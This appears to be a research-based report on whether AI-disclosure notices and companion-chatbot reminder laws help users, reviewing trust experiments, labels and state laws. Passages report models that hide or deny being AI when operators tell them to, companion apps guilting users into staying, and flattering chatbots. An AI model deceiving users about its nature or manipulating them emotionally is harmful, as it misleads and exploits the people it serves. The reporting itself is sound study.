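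One of the games was the trust game. In a typical version, a player might send a partner £4, which the experimenter triples to £12. If the partner returns £6, both are better off than if the first player had kept the money. But a player who expects the partner to keep everything will send nothing, so neither gains.

Players who knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner trusted and cooperated less in all five games, because they expected it to be selfish. But it usually chose whatever gave the two players the most money in total, so the distrust left both worse off. The exception was a game in which the players won more if they independently picked the same item from a list. ChatGPT was a poor partner in that game because it rarely picked the obvious item.

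When players weren't told whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did with a person. This suggests that uncertainty alone doesn't make people suspicious, at least in a single game with a stranger. Trust fell when players knew they were dealing with ChatGPT, whereas Zhou and colleagues found an average effect of almost zero on behavioural trust. The difference may be partly because the AI was acting for someone who stood to profit, so players may have been reacting to that person as well as the AI.

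### Admitting to having used AI

People can lose trust in someone who admits to using AI for their work. News reports often equate such admissions with a chatbot's notice that it is an AI, but people who hear an admission learn how someone they already know about did their work, whereas users who see a notice learn what they are dealing with. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on admissions with more than 5,000 people, which Ober (2025) describes in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after an admission, and investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use. Trust still fell when people were told that a human had reviewed the work or that AI had only proofread it.

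People also trust doctors less when told that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults read about a doctor who used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or about a doctor with no mention of AI. Average trust was 3.88 points without a mention of AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 with one. People were also less willing to book an appointment when AI was mentioned, even if the doctor used it only for paperwork.

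These results are poor evidence of how disclosing a chatbot affects trust. A student who thinks less of a professor for using AI may feel that the professor owed her essay some personal attention. She isn't owed that attention from a help-desk chatbot, so she has no similar reason to resent it. Combining the two kinds of study would exaggerate how much a notice on a chatbot affects trust.

Research on admitting AI use helps explain why people hide it. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people an email or social media post praising remote work, and said it was written by the sender alone, by the sender with AI help, or entirely by AI. Trust in the sender averaged about 5.6 out of 7 for unaided writing and 4.1 for writing entirely by AI. Yet participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7 on average, and predicted that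 such a disclosure would not make them view a text more negatively.

Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, though part of it may come from the wording. The general questions were about using AI to *help* write something, while trust fell most for text that an AI had written by itself. For a work email written with AI help, the drop in trust was too small to be significant. On social media, however, even AI help lowered trust from 5.59 to 4.80, so many people do seem to want disclosure but respond to it with less trust.

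Because disclosing AI use can lower trust, people have an incentive to conceal it, especially when they are unlikely to be caught. Ober reports that trust falls even further when someone else exposes the use of AI. Suppose admitting it lowers trust in a designer by 20 points and being exposed lowers it by 30. If she cares only about trust, she does better to keep quiet as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. Players in the economic games behaved in a way consistent with this incentive. When they could choose, they handed their decision to ChatGPT about 40% of the time, and they did so more often when their partner wouldn't find out.

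Companies face the same incentive on a larger scale. A lender that expects to lose four-fifths of its sales by identifying its bot has a strong reason not to, especially if its rivals don't identify theirs. This is a good argument for a legal duty over a voluntary code, since an enforced duty puts honest lenders on an equal footing with the rest. The same incentive also means that operators will be most tempted to break the rule where a notice would affect customers most.

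### Telling good advice from bad

An AI label that helped people match their trust to the quality of advice would widen the gap between their ratings of good and bad advice, but a label can also lower both ratings equally.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) found in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* that people trusted replies to health questions less when told a chatbot had written them. They took 65 health questions from Reddit, each with a doctor's reply and one from ChatGPT, and asked 1,454 people to rate one reply each. They labelled each reply as a doctor's or a chatbot's, regardless of who had written it. Average trust in ChatGPT's replies was 3.94 out of 5 under the doctor label and 3.58 under the chatbot label. For the doctors' replies, it was 3.12 and 2.76. The chatbot label lowered trust by 0.36 points for both, although readers thought ChatGPT's replies were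 much better.

"Better" here means preferred by readers, since the researchers didn't check the replies for medical accuracy. Health professionals had also preferred the chatbot's replies in an earlier comparison that used the full set of questions, but those replies were also much longer. The study dropped about two-fifths of its recruits, including those who couldn't say which author they had been told about.

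Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, showed 800 people in China true and false health news and advertisements, with or without a small warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI". The label had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the content was, whether it was true or false. But it made people slightly less willing to share true items and, if anything, slightly more willing to share false ones. The labelled group took part before the unlabelled one, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

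More encouragingly, believing that an AI had written an argument made people much better at telling good reasoning from bad, compared with believing that a human had. For *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. People who believed a human had written the comments rated the fallacious ones 3.35 out of 5 on average, while those who believed an AI had written them rated the same ones 2.53. The sound comments scored about the same under every label.

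But people who saw no label did just as well, rating the fallacies 2.40. The harm came from the false belief that a human was the author, and the AI label only avoided that harm. The table compares the three studies. Each figure is the average rating of the good material minus the average rating of the bad. All ratings used five-point scales except Li and Yang's, which used a seven-point scale. The figures for Nahar and colleagues are approximate.

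| Study | No label | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues: trust in health replies | not tested | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Li and Yang: perceived accuracy of health content | 1.16 | 1.13 | not tested |
| Nahar and colleagues: perceived logic of comments | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The AI label did not widen the gap in either study with an unlabelled group. A smaller experiment suggests that the label may do harm by lowering trust only in accurate answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had doctors sort answers by GPT-3, an early language model, into more and less accurate ones. They then showed 100 people a mixture of these and real doctors' answers under one of three labels. People trusted the accurate AI answers less under an AI label than under a doctor label, but the label made no detectable difference to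 trust in the inaccurate ones. With about 33 people per label, though, the study could easily have missed an effect on the inaccurate answers.

There is a little evidence that people read more carefully when they know an AI is the author. People in Nahar and colleagues' study finished about three minutes sooner if they believed a human had written the comments, alone or with AI help. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 Americans financial advice in different writing styles, and readers noticed the differences most when the advice was labeled as AI. But that comparison was exploratory, and the readers were responding to style, since all the versions had the same facts and reasoning. Correct labels had little effect overall.

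A label is more useful when the origin of something is evidence about whether it is true. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, compared with no label. That is sensible, because an image of a flooded street is good evidence of a flood only if it is a real photograph. But the truth of a written claim about ibuprofen doesn't depend on who wrote it, and *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) rightly distinguishes labels about origin from warnings about accuracy. Readers sometimes confuse the two. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024) found that the label made people doubt headlines even when they were true or a human had written them.

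A general fall in trust can still be worthwhile if bad advice harms users much more than sound advice helps them. In the earlier example of a chatbot that gives 80 sound pieces of advice and 20 bad ones, a notice that makes users ignore an equal share of each helps overall only if a bad piece does more than four times as much harm as a sound piece does good. That might be true of advice about drug interactions, where one mistake can put someone in hospital. It is surely true of unexpected calls about a bank account, most of which people should ignore. It is much less likely to be true of a chatbot that explains parking rules.

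To do better than this, users need a way to find out when the system is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people had repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants learned to rely more on a good adviser than a bad one only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The woman who asked the pharmacy's chatbot about ibuprofen is unlikely to get such feedback, so she could go back to it next month thinking its advice had worked.

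## Companion chatbots and repeated reminders

Someone may use a pharmacy's chatbot once a month, but a person with a companion chatbot may talk to it every night. Companion users probably chose their chatbot's name and face, so they don't need a notice to know it isn't human. Legislators worry instead that these users will become attached to the chatbot and withdraw from the people around them. Some states therefore require companies to repeat the notice during long conversations.

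### What the laws require

New York's rule took effect on 5 November 2025, three weeks after California's governor approved a narrower one. The table summarises the enacted text of each rule, from the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The source for the New York penalties is a law firm's summary, Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

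| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets timed reminders | All users | Users the company knows are minors |
| When | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | At least every three hours |
| Message | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

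Adults in California get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human, so someone who set up her own companion may never see one.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, as published by Public.Law, defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A general-purpose chatbot that only answers what people ask may not meet this definition, so a student who tells the chatbot helping with her essay about her mother's diagnosis might get no reminder.

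Three hours is also a long interval between reminders. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of 19 users of Replika, a popular companion chatbot, who spent an average of two to three hours a day with it. A New Yorker who chats for two and a half hours every evening would see the opening notice but never a timed reminder, and a fifteen-year-old in California with the same habit wouldn't get a timed reminder either. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's law doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins. If a break for dinner restarts the three-hour count, someone could spend five hours with a companion in one evening without a timed reminder.

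Some proposals would have companies tell users more. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), a March bill, would have required a notice in bold capitals, in at least 16-point type, stating that the companion is a computer program and "is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law doesn't include this statement, though critics sometimes describe it as if it did. North Carolina's proposed SB624 would make companies explain that a companion is a statistical model that mimics conversation, isn't sentient and doesn't feel love or lust. Users would have to acknowledge this when giving consent. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) describe SB624 with approval and suggest that legislators consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations.

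### The argument that reminders may do harm

In February 2026 the public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* arguing that repeated reminders may fail or even backfire. They explain their reasoning in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, and Campos-Castillo goes into more detail in an interview with Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*. Their argument has five premises:

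1. People who feel close to a chatbot already know it isn't human.
2. Knowing this doesn't stop them from becoming attached.
3. People confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human.
4. Confiding deepens attachment.
5. A reminder may distress a lonely or suicidal user.

Reminders won't prevent attachment if users already know they are talking to an AI and become attached anyway. Reminders could strengthen the attachment they are supposed to weaken if people also confide more because the listener isn't human.

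The evidence about knowledge and attachment comes mostly from interviews and surveys of current users. In one survey that Smith, Bradbury and Karney cite, 88% of 145 Replika users called the chatbot their "partner". *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a company changes their companion's personality. People can also know that a chatbot is a program and still believe that it has intentions. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) sets out to study this tension.

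These studies show convincingly that people can know a companion is an AI and still be attached to it, but not that reminders fail. Similarly, most smokers know that smoking causes cancer, but that doesn't tell us whether a warning on the packet makes them smoke less. The students in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, which suggests that knowing has some effect. But the conversation lasted only 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show how a reminder affects someone who has had a companion for a year.

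"Attachment" may also be too strong a word for what researchers have measured. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots. The studies did not show attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct addiction. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* separates affection, which makes someone want to return to a conversation, from dependence, which is how much she relies on the AI to manage distress and whether she can control her use. A law that counts hours treats two people who each spend an hour a day with a companion alike, even if only one of them is dependent on it.

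The premise that confiding deepens attachment has strong support in relationships between people. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites a meta-analysis linking confiding to liking and closeness. The evidence for chatbots is thinner. Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 Replika users, in a study described in *Replika in the Metaverse*, and found that relationships moved from superficial talk to emotional exploration as users trusted the chatbot more and told it more. That fits the premise, but users may equally have confided more because they had grown fonder of the chatbot.

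Confiding in a chatbot might harm users even if they don't become attached to it. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes an August paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the companion users who confided most had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Unhappy people with nobody else to talk to probably have more to confide, so this link may not support the blog's view that confiding in a machine backfires.

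The premise about distress is the most alarming and has the least evidence behind it. In research on what Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call a "bittersweet paradox", some users draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. From this they infer that a reminder could make a lonely user feel lonelier. They also infer that it could lead someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, because one young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message. One message can't show that a reminder would have increased the danger. Campos-Castillo also discusses two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots and had written about "shifting" to another reality, but she says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other troubles caused both.

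The people most likely to see repeated reminders seem to be more vulnerable than average. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts on Reddit contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups' posts. Many of the 18 users interviewed for the same research had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. It is therefore reasonable to worry that repeated reminders could harm these users, although nobody has measured the harm.

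The five premises are not entirely consistent. If a reminder changes nothing because users already know they are talking to an AI, it can't make them confide more either. A reminder can hurt without telling users anything new, just as a widow may cry when a letter arrives in her husband's name. But a reminder strong enough to hurt may also weaken the attachment, as legislators hope. The argument works better if the premises apply to different users, with many ignoring the reminder and a few taking it badly.

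### Whether people confide more in a machine

Researchers have run experiments to test one of the premises, that people confide because the listener isn't human. Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California published the best-known one, *It's only a computer*, in 2014. According to Hatmaker, in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, the team brought 239 adults to a laboratory, where a computer-generated character interviewed them the way a clinic interviews a new patient. The researchers told some participants that the character was fully automated and others that a person was operating it.

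Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people who believed they were talking only to a computer answered more honestly and openly and said they were less afraid of revealing things about themselves. Lucas attributes this to their feeling that nobody was observing their answers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Psychology Today Features Study Suggesting People Disclose More to Virtual Humans* (2014).

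That explanation limits what the result implies for reminders. Lucas and colleagues' participants had a reason to think someone might be listening, and the label removed it. Someone alone with a companion chatbot already assumes that nobody is listening, so repeating that it isn't human gives them no further reassurance. Any reassurance might also mislead them, because companion platforms, as Campos-Castillo points out, don't have the legal duties of confidentiality that therapists have. A reminder that the company keeps their messages would be more useful, and would probably make them confide less.

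In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner studied how confiding affects people afterwards by having 98 people chat online with a supposed chatbot or a supposed person. Those who confided in the supposed chatbot gained as much emotionally and psychologically, and felt as good about the relationship, as those who confided in the supposed person. *Replika in the Metaverse* adds that talking about feelings, and not just facts, was key to the psychological benefits.

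This finding gives some experimental support to the idea that confiding in a machine can create closeness with it. With about 49 people in each group, however, the study could have missed a difference of as much as 0.4 standard deviations. The finding also makes confiding seem less dangerous. If people feel better after telling a chatbot about a bad day, a reminder that stopped them from doing so would deprive them of that relief, at least that evening.

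In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) found no sign that people are more open with a machine. They asked 373 adults, recruited online, to imagine a mental-health consultation. Every participant read the same conversation, in which the patient felt cut off from friends and family and then had to say whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Some imagined talking to a doctor in person. Others saw the conversation as a text chat, either with a doctor or with a chatbot called MindGuideBot.

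Average willingness to confide was 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor by text and 3.85 with the chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in person was 0.59 standard deviations, but only the doctor's conversation was face to face, so the gap isn't purely an effect of talking to a machine. The two text chats are a better comparison, and the gap between them was 0.22 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Participants didn't feel significantly freer to talk in any one condition than in the others.

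Even the comparison between the text chats is weak, because most participants apparently suspected a machine whether they were told they were texting with a doctor or a chatbot. When Alsaad and colleagues asked participants whether they thought they had chatted with a machine, the doctor-by-text group averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group.

The conflict with Lucas and colleagues' findings probably has several causes. Their participants answered real questions about themselves, whereas Alsaad and colleagues' participants predicted what they would do, and people often predict their own behaviour badly. The doctor also had more to offer in the later study, because admitting to hearing voices is a step towards treatment if the listener is a psychiatrist but may seem pointless or risky if the listener is an app. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that distrust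 and privacy worries outweigh any relief at not being judged. People in 2026 also have more reason to wonder where their answers will end up than people in a university laboratory had in 2014.

Lucas and colleagues' result looks less typical beside Zhou and colleagues' review, in which people confided in machines and humans about equally on average. That average may include people who react in opposite ways. Someone who is ashamed of what she has to tell, and wants only the listener's attention, may well prefer a machine, and companion chatbots probably attract such people. But she won't necessarily tell the chatbot more each time a notice reminds her that it isn't human. The claim that reminders increase attachment depends on this effect, which nobody has tested.

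### The case for reminders

Companies have reasons to keep users talking to their chatbots. Microsoft judges its companion chatbot XiaoIce partly by the number of exchanges in each session, and Smith, Bradbury and Karney report that the average rose from five in the first version to 23 in the sixth. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with users whose companions ended every message with another question. When one man told his companion that its words had made him feel better, which might have been a natural place to stop, it immediately asked him to describe the feeling. A reminder that he is talking to an AI may be the only thing on his screen that suggests doing something else.

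New York's government seems to see reminders as a way to interrupt long conversations, since Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* lists them under "Interrupt extended use". An interruption could help even someone who learns nothing from it, so it needn't say that the chatbot isn't human. "You have been talking for three hours" would interrupt just as well, without bringing up a fact that makes some users sad.

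Evidence from a different kind of software suggests that the timing of reminders matters. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), 22 people tried tools meant to keep them on task at their computers. They found alerts helpful when they came just as they got distracted, but they easily ignored fixed messages that took no account of what they were doing. A reminder that repeats the same words every three hours resembles the messages they ignored.

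Interrupting an ordinary user with a reminder probably does little harm, because chatbots do less for loneliness than their makers suggest. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a two-week randomised study of 296 new university students. Chatting with a supportive AI "friend" reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student did become less lonely. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may even leave people lonelier. But researchers assigned these participants to talk to a chatbot, so the results are weaker evidence about an isolated person who has come to depend on one.

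The assumption that users already know they are talking to an AI is weakest for children. A ten-year-old may answer correctly that her companion is an AI and still think it misses her while she is at school. California's choice to limit timed reminders to minors makes sense for that reason, although she may not understand from the words "artificially generated and not human" that her companion doesn't miss her. The wording in North Carolina's bill would come closer to explaining this if someone put it in language a child understands.

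Adults who are losing touch with reality might also benefit, depending on what they believe. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on how chatbots and mental illness can reinforce each other, argues that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes it harder to judge whether a conversation is doing any good. It concedes that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot this way makes people easier to mislead. In one study it cites, the intelligence people attributed to a chatbot predicted changes in their beliefs better than the consciousness they attributed to it. Someone who thinks an all-knowing AI has chosen him to receive a revelation would already agree with New York's notice, so he needs to be told that the chatbot makes things up.

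People with cognitive impairments may literally forget that they are talking to an AI. Carers and professionals interviewed for *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) valued prompts that interrupt a conversation or steer the user towards other people, because they feared that AI would crowd out already fragile relationships. Users didn't always welcome the interruptions, particularly when the AI was easier to reach than anyone else. A reminder to call a friend is also of little use to someone who has no friends, though the users' reluctance doesn't prove the carers wrong.

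Reminders also cost companies almost nothing, but if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right about distress, the users bear the main cost.

### How to test reminders

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of repeated reminders among companion chatbot users. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites evaluations in which standard disclaimers often had little effect in real use, but a weak average effect wouldn't rule out harm to a few people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 participants either chatted with Replika or played games for three weeks while researchers tracked their social lives. A similar study could test reminders by giving everyone a companion chatbot and varying the reminders they receive.

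A future study should recruit people who already use a companion chatbot and who say at the start that they know it is an AI. Participants could be randomly assigned reminders that suggest a break, state that the companion isn't human, do both or do neither. If suggesting a break shortened sessions and stating that the companion isn't human only upset people, legislators could keep the suggestion and drop the statement. Another group could read that the companion has no feelings and that the company stores what they write.

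The researchers would also need to vary the timing. Reminders every three hours would reach too few people, so they might appear after 45 minutes instead. If the conversation was about grief, loneliness or another painful subject, the software could delay the reminder for half the participants until the subject changed. That would test both Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's suggestion that harm depends on what the user is talking about and Frei and Sparzynski's nearly opposite proposal to show reminders only in emotional conversations.

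The main outcomes should be measured over at least several weeks and include how much people rely on the companion when upset, how lonely they are, how much time they spend with other people and how much they confide. A short question about mood before and after each reminder would catch distress that a monthly survey would miss. Measuring only minutes in the app could mislead, since a user might leave to see a friend or because the reminder had made her miserable.

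Such a trial would need about 800 people across the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for each sentence. Testing whether the effect differs by that much between lonely users and others would take about 3,100 people, even if half the participants were lonely. For ethical reasons, the researchers would have to exclude people in immediate danger of suicide and watch the rest closely. If none of 1,500 people who saw reminders attempted suicide, the true rate during the trial could still be as high as one in 500.

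To study harms that rare, researchers would need companies' own records. New York has required reminders for adults since November 2025, and most states haven't. Researchers could therefore compare changes in usage and crisis messages in New York with changes elsewhere, much as economists compared consumer credit cards with business ones. The comparison would be imperfect because New York began requiring companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking on the same day, and some companies may have shown the reminders nationwide.

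## Rules that might protect users better than a notice

Besides requiring a notice, legislators can regulate how a chatbot answers questions about itself, how it is designed, and what duties its provider has to users. Some states have started to do so. Hardly anyone has tested the newer rules directly, so most of the evidence comes from short experiments and from other industries.

### Truthful answers and a ban on claiming to be human

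Gausen and colleagues want every model to admit to being an AI when someone asks directly, which they call "disclosure by design". A caller who suspects that a clinic's receptionist is software could then ask and get a truthful answer. Because this behavior is trained into the model, it should work wherever the model is used, including on phone lines, which can't show a banner, and on websites where the company has left the banner off. It also doesn't interrupt people who enjoy role-play. Under the proposed rules, a companion chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because the question is about its role, but it must drop the role if the user asks whether it is human.

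Older systems often failed to answer clearly when asked if they were human. Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, asked two popular assistants 100 versions of "Are you a robot?" Amazon's Alexa confirmed that it wasn't human in 15 of its answers, but clearly in only two. Google Assistant confirmed it in 35.

Gausen and colleagues published a larger test in March 2026. They asked six text models whether they were AIs, using 20 wordings and 35 different sets of operator instructions, and repeated everything ten times. With ordinary assistant instructions, most of the models disclosed that they were AIs almost every time, though one from the voice company Hume did so much less often. When given a human character, most disclosed it less than half the time, and the rate fell further if they were told to stay in character. When the instructions ordered them to conceal it, every text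 model's rate fell below 1.5%. Even with an added general instruction to disclose, the rate under orders to conceal stayed below 25% and was often zero.

The researchers also tested two of the models by voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while Hume's model showed no consistent pattern. A regulator who tested only a company's text chat could therefore misjudge how often its phone line discloses that it is an AI.

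The researchers counted evasive answers as failures along with outright denials, so these rates don't show how often the models lied. They also asked only one question per conversation, in English, and developers have since replaced these models. But the results suggest that the obstacle has changed since 2021. Most of the models could answer truthfully, but stopped when the operator's instructions conflicted with doing so. That is a reason to put a legal duty on operators as well as on the developers who train the models.

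Washington State will require operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and will let consumers sue over violations (Mayer Brown, 2026). The governor signed the law on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Tobey and colleagues think the requirement goes further than any other state's companion law, because several others forbid such claims only when the user is a minor.

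An earlier draft from the Washington State Legislature would have required operators to prevent these claims outright. The legislature later added the words "reasonable measures". The change makes sense for software whose answers vary, since one bad reply in a million doesn't show that a company was careless. It also leaves courts to decide what counts as reasonable, and a standard set of questions like Gausen and colleagues' could help them.

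However, the law has a large gap because, as Hunton notes, it excludes certain business-oriented bots and general virtual assistants. It probably would not cover the Bland AI bot in the mock dermatology call, even though patients who answer the phone are much more likely to expect a human than users who set up their own AI companion.

The main objection, as with Utah's rule for sellers, is that people who are completely fooled never ask. Gausen and colleagues concede this, and give the example of scammers who copy a relative's voice to demand a ransom. They reply that fraudsters would have to risk being asked or work harder to suppress the truthful answer. That is a modest benefit against criminals, but the rule is more useful against lawful businesses, because an inspector can call the number and ask.

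Tobey and colleagues report that several companion laws, and at least eight others, prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental-health professionals. Colorado's law also covers claims to be a dietitian or lawyer, among other professions. These bans may reduce misplaced reliance more than a ban on claiming to be human, because a user can know she is typing to software and still believe that a licensed therapist oversees it.

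### Limits on humanlike and emotional design

Legislators can also restrict the features that make people respond to a chatbot as they would to a person. In the freight calls, for example, filler words more than offset the effect of the AI disclosure.

Experiments on emotional pressure give a stronger reason to regulate design. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps reply when users say goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Another 2025 study, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that chatbots that took users' side in personal conflicts made users surer they were right and less willing to make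 amends. Users still trusted those chatbots more, which suggests that competition won't get rid of flattery.

New York's new law for minors goes furthest in this direction. Until it passed, New York was one of only two states, out of twelve with companion laws, whose law gave minors no extra protection, according to Tobey and colleagues. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features, grouped here by what they have in common.

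| Aim | Features barred for minors |
|---|---|
| Stop the chatbot from passing for a person | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions; deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature |
| Stop it from simulating a relationship | Implying a personal, professional or authority relationship; offering personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; raising the user's emotions unprompted; other such features that the attorney general adds by regulation |
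| Limit memory and compulsive use | Using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails |
| Keep out dangerous content | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; sexually explicit material |

The law covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, so it applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as companions. It exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts chatbots made only for customer service, research or technical help, provided they can't respond on other topics. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

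Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group, supported the bill as a way to stop chatbots from simulating companionship with children. The Business Council, the state's largest business lobby, opposed an earlier draft in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. The final text dropped two of the provisions the Council objected to, a ban on words such as "I" and "me" and a right for individuals to sue, but its other objections still apply.

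One objection is that a chatbot could break the law even if it clearly discloses that it is an AI. The Council wanted disclosure to count as a defence. That would make sense if deception about the chatbot's nature were the only harm, but people in the farewell experiments stayed because of how the chatbot replied, and a banner wouldn't have changed its replies. A disclosure defence would let a company avoid liability for the design by posting a notice that does little to counteract it.

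The Council has a stronger case that the law is too broad. It gives the example of an AI tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer", which might count as both an opinion and flattery. An earlier draft barred only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final text dropped this condition (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can issue rules to clarify this, but the law takes effect only two months after the governor signed it.

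The limit on memory could even make chatbots less safe. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is recovering from an eating disorder, and on Tuesday asks it for a quick way to lose weight. Read literally, the law stops the chatbot from using what she wrote on Monday to give her a more careful answer. Legislators could fix this by letting a chatbot use earlier conversations to protect the user but not to deepen the relationship.

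Adults may have to prove their age. The law defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, but an operator can't offer the restricted features to anyone without first checking their age by an approved method. A user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough. The Business Council objects that companies would have to collect sensitive data about everyone, and Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) raised a similar worry about Washington's bill. New York's law partly addresses this concern. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them, and must generally delete the data right after the check. They can also avoid checks by removing the features for everyone in New York, but then adults who want a companion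 would lose it.

The free-speech objection is harder to judge. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. The same year, a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the companion chatbot company Character.AI, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. New York's rules on sexual material therefore look safer in court than its rules on opinions and flattery.

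The Business Council warns that schools might withdraw AI tutors, which would most hurt students whose families can't afford private tutoring. The final text has no general exemption for education, though a tutor that can discuss only what it teaches might qualify as technical assistance. California has gone further with chatbot toys. DanvilleSanRamon reports that the state's governor signed a four-year moratorium on such toys for children under 16.

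The evidence supports some of New York's twelve limits better than others. Experiments give good reason to restrict emotional pressure and flattery about personal decisions, at least for adults. Few people would defend a chatbot that urges a child to keep secrets. We have much less reason to think that a tutor's praise harms anyone. Nobody has tested the whole set of limits on minors.

### Help at the moment of decision

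The woman who asked about ibuprofen needs to know whether the answer she got is right. A statement of how uncertain the answer is, a source she can check, or a prompt to think before she accepts it might help her judge. Each could improve calibration in a way that an AI label can't, because each can affect her trust in good and bad answers differently.

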